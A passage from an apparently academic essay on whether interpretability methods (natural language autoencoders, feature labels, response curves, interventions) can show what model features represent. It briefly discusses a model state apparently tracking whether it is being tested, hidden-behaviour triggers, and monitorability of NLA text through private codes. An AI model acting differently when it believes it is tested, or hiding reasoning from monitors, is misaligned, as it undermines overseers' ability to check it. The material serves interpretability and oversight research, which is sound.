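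Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would pass the same three checks. The NLA's text describes the state as a belief about being tested, and none of the checks tests that description against these alternatives. This objection seems right, and prompts that sound artificial but come from real users might help separate the possibilities.

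### What a good reconstruction shows

Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that a text can identify a state without describing it correctly. Suppose an NLA writes that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. Any credit the second part earns is for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original, so a false account of what the model is deciding could earn as much credit as a true one.

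The edited words in the rabbit experiment affected what the model did, so the experiment might look like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does only by adding the difference to the model and reading the output. The reply is good, but in making it they concede that the NLA's text was informative in this case. They argue that the confirmation came from the intervention and could not have come from the FVE.

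Their objection also depends on what a description is for. When a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but Šekrst and Geld think only the first helps to explain how the model reached its answer. Either phrase is enough to tell someone what the feature represents. If reconstruction reliably led to phrases like these, it would confirm what a feature represents but leave its role unexplained.

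The text is often wrong about content too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about other details. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims did not become rarer during training. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

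*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also describes a more drastic test. The researchers had Claude write false statements about each passage for the warm start, then trained an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were still false at the end of training. An NLA can therefore reach a high FVE with text that is almost entirely untrue. But a few true words may explain much of this score. Claude usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly even when asked to write falsehoods, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which deals with that token, reached 0.67. The normal NLA was also inaccurate, with only 7.6% of its claims true by the end of training, so the larger Claude NLAs may behave differently.

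Two other experiments changed one claim at a time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to test which of two texts better matched an activation. The NLA's own text matched better than a text about an activation from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time, over 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7%, this is not clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own text was true, which may have lowered the result, because if the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim shouldn't make much difference.

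Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them, which is a lower bound because the method misses many claims that matter. But paraphrasing the text did little harm and hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the text's gist. Dingeto also found that much of the specific information was missing from the activation. These results are weaker evidence against the optimistic view than they may seem. If an activation contains only the gist of a passage and the NLA invents details, language has not failed to express anything, although a reader still can't tell which details to believe.

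It would be worse for the view if the words no longer had their ordinary meanings. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which "Korean", say, conveys something unrelated to Korea. Paraphrasing should destroy such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the Claude NLAs' text, shuffled its points and translated it into French, and FVE dropped only slightly each time. In Denamganaï's test, a rewrite by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the text for a different activation. But codes can arise, as Dingeto found by training small NLAs on artificial stories whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor got little from this wording but could still use the true claims.

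Developers can reduce the number of false claims by penalising them, but this can also make the text vaguer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude grade each text for accuracy and added the grade to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, which is a safe way to avoid error. Adding the grade only for the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with much less vagueness. But Claude could check claims only against the passage and its likely continuations, so the grade neither rewarded true claims about what the model itself was doing nor penalised false ones.

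### Why unexplained variance is not missing meaning

FVE measures the distance between lists of numbers, and the size of a difference in the numbers is a poor guide to its importance. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that 70% of an activation's content can be put into words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total variance of a model's activations is 1, and that a feature is on in 1% of activations, moving each of them by 0.5 in a direction that nothing else uses. The variance due to this feature is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5², or about 0.0025. An NLA that never mentioned the feature would therefore lose only about 0.0025 of FVE, even if the feature determined whether the model refused dangerous requests. Conversely, leaving out a direction in which activations vary a great deal would lower FVE a lot, even if no later layer used that direction.

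Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last twelve tokens of each passage instead of a description of the activation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They used Qwen3-8B, but the score is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for their Claude NLAs. A text could therefore score quite well by quoting the input and leaving the reconstructor to infer the activation from it.

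Better reconstruction can even come with less of the information researchers want. Bazzani and Mossing used NLA text to judge when a book was written, a question Qwen3-8B itself answers poorly, and to find out how the model had solved mathematics problems. Results on both tasks improved early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the reconstructor replaced details useful to a reader. Among the Claude models, the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE and the best results on four of five tests of what its text revealed, though the models differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

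The unexplained part also depends on when training stops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would presumably have captured some of what their NLAs missed. They take seriously the possibility that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, can't be put into words at all. But FVE, however high or low, is not evidence about whether such information exists.

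### Labels for single features

For SAE features, we can test more directly whether labels capture everything. If they did, a language model could work out which features are active from the text and the labels alone, without the SAE. EleutherAI, a research group, tried this with an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that has about 131,000 features, around 50 of which fire on any one token. Llama 3.1 8B read a short passage and a feature's label, then judged whether the feature was firing on the last token.

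Working from the labels, a Llama model identified 42% of the active features. A version nearly nine times as large identified 44%, so the main weakness was probably the labels, not the model reading them. Telling the smaller model how well each label had scored in earlier tests raised its figure to 58%. The model had more trouble with inactive features. It correctly ruled out about 90% of them, but the remaining 10% came to some 13,000 false positives, against 50 features that were active. EleutherAI estimates that a usable simulation would have to rule out at least 99.9%. The labels were also a poor guide to how strongly an active feature was firing, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best between predicted and actual strength.

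EleutherAI asks whether the features that the model missed are impossible to interpret or just poorly labeled. Supporters of the view that any feature can be put into words will say the labels are poor, and they may be right, because the labels were generated automatically. However, they could give the same answer after any failure. Experiments like this one can show how far existing labels fall short, but they can't rule out better ones.

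Labels can also be accurate without distinguishing one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two small models that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 layers. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty about which feature it is as choosing among seven equally likely features.

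The usual scoring method can't detect this problem, because "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours, using passages on which only one of the two fires. A judge with the right label should be able to tell which passages belong to the feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right only half the time. NLAs have a similar weakness, since their training never requires a text to fit one activation better than a similar one.

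Two features in different layers may represent the same thing, in which case they should share a label. But some of the "plural nouns" features seem to differ in content. The experts noted that some fired in algebra and others in scientific writing, and that some predicted words such as "are" and "were". The short labels left out these differences, but the experts had already put them into words, which supports the optimistic view.

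### New words for what a model has learned

A supporter of the view can also admit that existing words are not enough. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, John Hewitt predicts that the concepts machines learn will become too complex for our current vocabulary, and proposes adding to it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

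A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary and collected 2,100 examples. Each example had a question that ended by requesting the kind of answer the new word named, followed by an answer with a certain property, such as being a single sentence or being wrong. They then trained only the new word's embedding, until the word alone made the model produce such answers.

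Next, they asked the model what the word meant. In one version it listed synonyms. In another it answered twelve questions, and a stronger model condensed the answers into a description. To check the result, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description, a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. If the replacement is right, the model should behave as it did with the new word.

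Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each prompt closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. Over seven properties, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, the long descriptions 83%, and the first synonyms 25%. The new word for answers that overuse "like" closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32%, so a model can evidently learn to do something without being able to describe it well. The researchers suspect that the model had used "like" a lot when answering the questions, without ever saying that this was what the word meant.

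Some synonyms worked for the model but made no sense to people. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request worked even better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to four. Someone who read that the new word meant "lack" would not know that it had to do with length. Plug-in evaluation, like reconstruction, therefore can't show by itself that a description is useful to a human reader.

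The experiment also began with properties the researchers could already describe, since they had asked another model to write answers with those properties. To use the method on an undescribed feature, somebody would have to collect passages on which the feature fires and train a new word on them. The word would then stand for whatever the passages had in common, which might just be something that often accompanies the feature's content.

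A new word of this kind resembles "that shade" in McDowell's reply to Evans. Examples fix its meaning, so it needs no definition. It also avoids the memory problem that Kelly raised, because the model can keep using the word in new prompts that don't include the examples. Hewitt and colleagues could also combine new words, for example to ask for a flattering, single-sentence answer. But adding a word to a model doesn't show researchers what the word stands for, so at first only the model can use it correctly.

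The researchers could still learn it the way children learn many words, by seeing it used. They could request answers of the new kind to many different questions and look for what the answers share. If they succeeded, they would have a concept that no existing English word expresses, and they could describe a feature that previously had no description. This would work only if people could see the pattern in the examples, which has proved very hard with feature 7541 in Gemma 2 2B.

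## The view that a feature's responses show what it represents

On another view, a full record of the inputs that make a feature fire, and of similar inputs that don't, would be enough to show what the feature represents, even if nobody could describe it in words.

One argument for this view is that developmental psychologists and animal behaviour researchers already apply the same standard to creatures that can't talk. They credit infants and animals with representations because of the differences those infants and animals respond to. Beck's case that animals represent quantities, for example, depends on which amounts they can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Peacocke now considers infants and animals the most important reason to think that perception has nonconceptual content. They seem to see much of what adults see, such as a brown tree in green grass, without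 the concepts needed to describe it. Anyone who thinks that only a description can confirm what a feature represents has to explain why infants and animals don't have to describe what they represent.

### The drawbridge experiment

Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after watching someone cover it with a cloth. He concluded that, for them, the toy no longer exists. But an infant has to move the cloth to reach the toy, and young infants may be unable to combine these actions.

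Looking is much easier. In the habituation method, an experimenter shows an infant the same thing repeatedly until the infant looks at it for much less time than at first. The experimenter then alternates it with something new. An infant who looks longer at the new thing must be able to tell the two apart.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, extended the method to physically impossible events. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used it with 24 infants aged about four and a half months. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Experimenters then placed a box behind the screen for half of the infants, where the screen would hide it as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event,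 it swung all the way down, because an experimenter had secretly lowered the box out of its path.

These infants looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible event for 17.7. The other infants saw the same two movements with no box and looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds, so the longer swing was apparently not more interesting in itself. Baillargeon concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. At three and a half months, only infants who had habituated quickly showed the effect.

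Elizabeth Spelke takes results like these as evidence that infants have a simple concept of an object and reason with it. Some philosophers disagree because they think having a concept requires being able to justify judgements. Others disagree because they apply Evans's Generality Constraint, and infants' knowledge of how objects move seems to belong to a specialised system whose contents they can't freely combine with other thoughts. If either group is right, the infants represent the box nonconceptually. (Psychologists use "conceptual" differently. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, call an interpretation conceptual if it credits infants with expectations of any kind.) The experiment can't settle this dispute, but its main result doesn't depend on the answer. If Baillargeon's interpretation is right, the infants' looking depended on a box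 they could no longer see, and she discovered this without any report from them.

### Surprise or familiarity

The drawbridge result has another possible explanation. Infants usually look longer at new things, but they may look longer at a familiar one if they haven't finished taking it in. The impossible event was also the one with the familiar 180-degree swing. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) varied impossibility and familiarity separately. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events and then showed every infant the same four, so that the impossible event was familiar to some and new to others. Looking times depended on whether the swing or the presence of the block had changed since habituation. Whether the event was impossible explained no further variation (p = 0.92). In a second experiment, infants who had seen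 the first event fewer times were more likely to look longer at the familiar swing, as this explanation predicts.

This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't explain all of the original result. If infants simply preferred the familiar swing, Baillargeon's control infants, who saw the same swings with no box, should have preferred it too, and they didn't. Each group in these comparisons had only about twelve infants, so either result could be partly due to chance.

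A much larger body of data suggests that infants do respond to unexpectedness itself. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 1,899 infants. Infants looked at unexpected events 0.29 standard deviations longer than at expected ones, and at events that were only visually new 0.24 longer than at familiar ones. The two effects seem to have different causes, because only the effect of unexpectedness varied with the infants' age and only the effect of visual novelty varied with how thoroughly they had habituated. One of two statistical tests found signs of publication bias, so the figure for unexpectedness may be too high.

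The choice of response also matters. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) found that six-month-olds looked longer both at a new object and at one that an experimenter had secretly switched. Only their glances at other people (social looking) distinguished the two cases. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* describes an experiment that measured pupil size and compared outcomes that looked identical, so only what the infants had seen earlier could make one surprising. Psychologists still disagree about whether to keep using surprise as a measure. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it, while Paulus (2022) argues that it relies on too many questionable assumptions.

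### From looking times to response curves

Features are easier to test than infants. Researchers can read a feature's activation directly, whereas many things affect how long an infant looks. Researchers can also run a model on millions of texts, while Baillargeon had to exclude four infants because they became fussy or drowsy after a handful of trials.

The simplest test uses held-out examples, which are passages that played no part in forming a hypothesis about the feature. A more demanding test uses near misses, which are inputs that resemble the feature's examples but should not make it fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description as weakly supported if it only fits selected examples, and as better supported if it also predicts the response to unseen passages and near misses. The right near misses depend on the claim being tested. A feature for a grammatical pattern should keep firing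 when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not.

One of the infant studies that Margoni and colleagues discuss shows how precise such a comparison can be. Infants aged five and a half months watched a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in it, and they looked longer than usual when the rabbit did not appear in the window. Other infants were first shown two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. This gave them a way to explain the same event, and they showed no surprise at it. Both groups saw an identical event, so its appearance could not account for the difference in their reactions.

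Graded stimuli vary one quantity in small steps. Plotting a feature's strength against that quantity gives a response curve. Researchers could draw one for each of the line-length features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers can collect some of this evidence without a label. They could take a passage on which a feature fires, change one word at a time, and keep the smallest changes that stop the feature from firing. Each change would give a pair of nearly identical texts, with the feature active on only one of them. These pairs specify the feature's content by example, as a colour chart specifies shades. To check them, someone could study the pairs and then predict the feature's response to new texts.

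### Characters or words

Suppose a feature fires most strongly about ten words into a line. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) An average word takes up six characters, including the space after it, so these places are also about 60 characters into the line. On natural text, "ten words so far" and "60 characters so far" would both be good labels. To separate them, a researcher constructs lines from unusually short or long words and measures the feature at the end of each:

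| Line | Words | Characters | Expected if it tracks words | Expected if it tracks characters | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 10 | 60 | High | High | 8.0 |
| Short words | 10 | 30 | High | Low | 0.3 |
| Short words | 20 | 60 | Low | High | 7.7 |
| Long words | 10 | 120 | High | Low | 0.0 |
| Long words | 5 | 60 | Low | High | 7.9 |

The measured strengths fit the number of characters rather than the number of words. The researcher then keeps the text at ten words and gradually lengthens the words. At 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 characters, the strengths are 0.3, 4.2, 8.0, 4.0 and 0.2. This curve is more informative than the phrase "about 60 characters" because it also shows how quickly the response falls on either side.

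However, the researcher knew which lines to write because she already had both hypotheses. With an undescribed feature, she would have to change passages more or less blindly, and she might never produce a line of twenty two-letter words. The infant experiments are limited as a guide to this work for the same reason. Baillargeon could design events to test what the infants expected because she could describe it, even though they couldn't.

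### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If people can learn a feature's pattern from examples, researchers may not need to know in advance what they are looking for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. The program combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that might explain AlphaZero's plans, then tried to teach them to people.

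They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of an inferior one. They found the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which

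v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a vector points towards something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They could then search for other positions where the vector met the same conditions and use them as examples of the concept.

This produced many candidates, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. The earlier version learned much more from the concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

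To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns in the activations produced by AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in the activations produced by human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. A vector can pass this test and still correspond to something chess players know, because the test compares two collections of games and doesn't measure what people understand.

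Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody ever gave them labels for the concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the changes varied so much between concepts that it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even with that larger error, the gain is unlikely to be pure chance.

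Schut and colleagues had trouble describing what the grandmasters might have learned. They summarised one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". For another, they discussed two puzzles in which AlphaZero prepares an unusual sacrifice with a quiet move, and they acknowledged that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. One grandmaster still went from solving none of the four puzzles for that concept to solving two of four new ones.

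Success on new examples is good evidence that a set of examples has something learnable in common, and it shows that researchers can test for this without a label. A grandmaster who came to recognise new cases reliably would meet Kelly's condition for having a concept, even without a name for it. The concept would have no description yet, but it could be given one, since players who shared it could coin a word.

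The grandmasters' scores are weaker evidence of what they learned. A score measures how often a player found AlphaZero's move, but the player may have found it for a different reason. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. Having other grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero positions would help test this, as a similar control did with the student network. A more direct test would be to show players pairs of similar positions and ask which one fits the concept vector. The study also gives little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only those that had passed the teachability filter.

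Other chess models may have concepts that players lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a strong model, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. This drop doesn't show that the deeper layers contain new concepts.

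### Properties that occur together

The main objection to relying on responses is that any record of them fits many properties. Even after the researcher has ruled out words, other explanations of the line-length feature remain. If every line in her texts wraps at 80 characters, a feature that peaks 60 characters into a line also peaks 20 characters from its end, so it might track the characters remaining rather than the characters so far. She can test this with lines that wrap at 100 characters, where the feature should still peak at 60 if it tracks characters so far, but at 80 if it tracks characters remaining. The feature might also track the number of tokens, so she would have to vary that too.

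Supporters of the view can reply that each rival interpretation suggests another test, and that science usually progresses this way. They can say the objection shows that a given record of responses is incomplete, not that responses are the wrong evidence.

The reply works for rival properties that somebody thinks of and can separate, but some properties may be impossible to separate by any test. Responses alone also don't show which activations are errors. About 19% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature fired were not in Arabic script. These could be mistakes, or the feature could represent something broader than Arabic. Deciding between these readings takes further evidence, perhaps about what the feature is for. Responses don't show whether the model uses the feature either, so that requires causal tests.

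### False discoveries among thousands of features

Researchers who examine many features will also find some that match a property by chance. If they test 512 features that have nothing to do with sentiment, using the usual 5% significance threshold, about 26 will seem related to it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries.

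Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and the 512 most active features of an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M. For each feature, a program generated a knockoff, a set of fake activations with the same pattern of correlations as the real ones. The program didn't use the labels, so a knockoff contains no information about sentiment beyond what is already in the real features.

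A classifier then received the real features and the knockoffs together and learned to predict sentiment. It gave each real feature j a weight βⱼ and its knockoff a weight β̃ⱼ. The feature's score is the difference in their sizes:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. The method selects every feature that scores at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

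(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. The rule therefore allows at most 11 features to have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, since a feature for dates or commas could be real and fail this test because it has nothing to do with sentiment. Being selected doesn't show what a feature represents either. A feature for the word "boring" would help predict sentiment without representing sentiment in general.

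The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, not to these 129 features specifically. The limit also depends on how well a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) approximates the features' activations. A good fit is doubtful for SAE features, many of which are zero most of the time.

A researcher with one undescribed feature could try the method in reverse, listing measurable properties of the text and testing which ones help to predict the feature's activation. This would protect her against chance matches in a long list, but it wouldn't help much with properties that occur together. In ordinary lines, the numbers of words and characters rise together so closely that a knockoff of either count with the right correlations would be almost a copy of the original. The method would then have little power to detect either property, and she would still need lines in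 which the two counts don't rise together.

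## The view that intervention is the test

Even a complete record of what makes a feature fire doesn't show whether the model uses it. On another view, researchers should therefore confirm a feature by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. They don't need a label for this if they have another basis for the prediction. Sun and colleagues, for example, had no label for the casino pair, but they could still predict that pushing Gemma towards one of the features would make its text resemble the passages on which that feature fires.

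Šekrst and Geld note that interpretability researchers have relied on intervention for most of the field's short history. They think its strength as a test is that it doesn't depend on the explanation. If someone is wrong about what a feature does, changing the feature should not have the effect they expect.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Let h be an activation, d the direction of a feature (scaled to length 1) and f the feature's strength. Ablation removes the feature, usually by setting its strength to zero, which turns h into h − f d. If the output stays the same, the model probably didn't need the feature for that input. Steering adds a chosen amount s of the direction, giving h + s d, to test whether the feature can change the output.

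An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on both and copies the feature's strength from the source run into the base run:

h_base + (f_source − f_base) d

The rest of the activation stays as it was in the base run, so any change in the output must come from the copied component and should reflect whatever that component encoded in the source run. If the proposed feature spans several dimensions, the researcher copies all of them together.

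Almost any edit disturbs a model slightly, so each of these methods needs a control. Researchers usually repeat the edit with a random direction or with an unrelated feature that fires about as often.

### Scoring a hypothesis by its swaps

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following and matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. If the match is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and swapping the corresponding part of the network should produce the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps in which the two outputs match.

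In an invented example, a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and storing their sum along a certain direction. The base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 7. If the researcher is right, copying the value along that direction from the source to the base will replace the stored 5 with a 6, and the model will answer 10 instead of 9. The researcher tries 200 such swaps and gets the predicted answer in 184, for an accuracy of 0.92.

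She then repeats the swaps with a random direction, which never changes the answer. The random direction still scores 0.10, because in 20 of the 200 swaps the base and source have the same opening sum, so the hypothesis predicts no change. In the other 180 swaps, the proposed direction is right 164 times and the random one is never right.

A network can give correct answers without following the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four possible inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. The algorithm has two variables, each with 16 possible pairings of base and source, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong output.

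An accuracy of 0.92 could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore proposes looking for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeds. If all 16 failures in the invented example involved sums above ten, the researcher would learn that the model handles large sums differently.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method in which the variable can lie along directions that mix many neurons, not only in a single neuron. A program can search for directions that make the swaps succeed, and researchers then test those directions on new inputs.

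However, a more flexible search makes success less informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can take any form. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids this result but assumes that models store information linearly. High accuracy is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if that assumption holds.

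### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known intervention of this kind. They tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, works out that the state is Texas before it answers "Austin", or has memorised the answer. They trained a replacement model, which imitates parts of Haiku using 30 million features, and traced how those features influenced one another. Sorting the important features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital" gave them a hypothesis about Haiku. They fixed the groups before testing the hypothesis on Haiku itself.

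They first suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

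Next, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The same swap worked with places that aren't US states, but they had to activate those features more strongly, perhaps because the features fit less naturally into the process.

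Lindsey and colleagues had labels for all these groups, but the main prediction didn't depend on them. Someone who had never heard of Texas or California could have found the features between the city and the answer in each run and predicted that swapping them would make the Dallas prompt end with the Oakland prompt's answer. The swap would have confirmed that the features carry whatever about the city determines the capital.

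Šekrst and Geld point out that the features belong to the replacement model, not to Haiku. But the researchers measured the effects in Haiku's own output, so if the replacement misrepresented Haiku, its predictions would tend to fail. The method also takes a lot of work for each prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Moving along the line-length curve

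A stronger case for doing without everyday words comes from the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track line length. To study it, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku could usually predict where the next break would come.

Ablating the six dimensions that contain the curve had a large effect on Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The control was ablating six random dimensions.

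Gurnee and colleagues then edited the count itself. In one passage wrapped at 50 characters, the current line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit and Haiku breaks the line. Let μ₄₂ be the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c the average at some other count c. The researchers replaced the activation a with

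a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

If the curve represents the count, Haiku should write "aluminum" when c is about 40 or less and break the line when c is higher. They made this edit at the last two tokens in three early layers, and changing only the six dimensions altered Haiku's decision.

Researchers could design this experiment because the curve's geometry shows what to add to an activation to turn 42 into 30. They could not have worked that out from the phrase "characters since the last line break" alone. Someone who found the curve without knowing what it measured could number the positions along it, record what happened when they moved the model to a few of them, and predict the effect of moving it to the positions in between. If those predictions were right, they would be evidence that the curve represents a quantity the model uses, even before anyone had named it.

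The geometry also led Gurnee and colleagues to predict, correctly, that Haiku uses more than one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to estimate the room left on a line. The first head they found performs a rotation that lines up each count with a slightly larger line width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between matching points (1 if two directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular) is at most about 0.25, and afterwards it is close to 1. But this head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it can't measure the space precisely on its own.

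Labels were less useful here. Before Gurnee and colleagues tested the features on specially constructed text, they had dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages on which the features fired didn't make clear how they differed. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automatic labels often miss what such features do in other models too.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variation in the model's average activations. Ablating them greatly increased its line-breaking errors, while ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect.

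They then used the geometry to improve the model. An ideal helix places the count v at the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T),

where T is the number of characters in one full turn. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to bring the model's activations closer to this shape, without ever rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. It's hard to see why this would work if the helix had nothing to do with how the model counts. But when they copied only the improved positions on the helix into the original model, the error fell just to 12.9. Training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions, so the helix is only part of the explanation.

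### Three checks on a neutrino model

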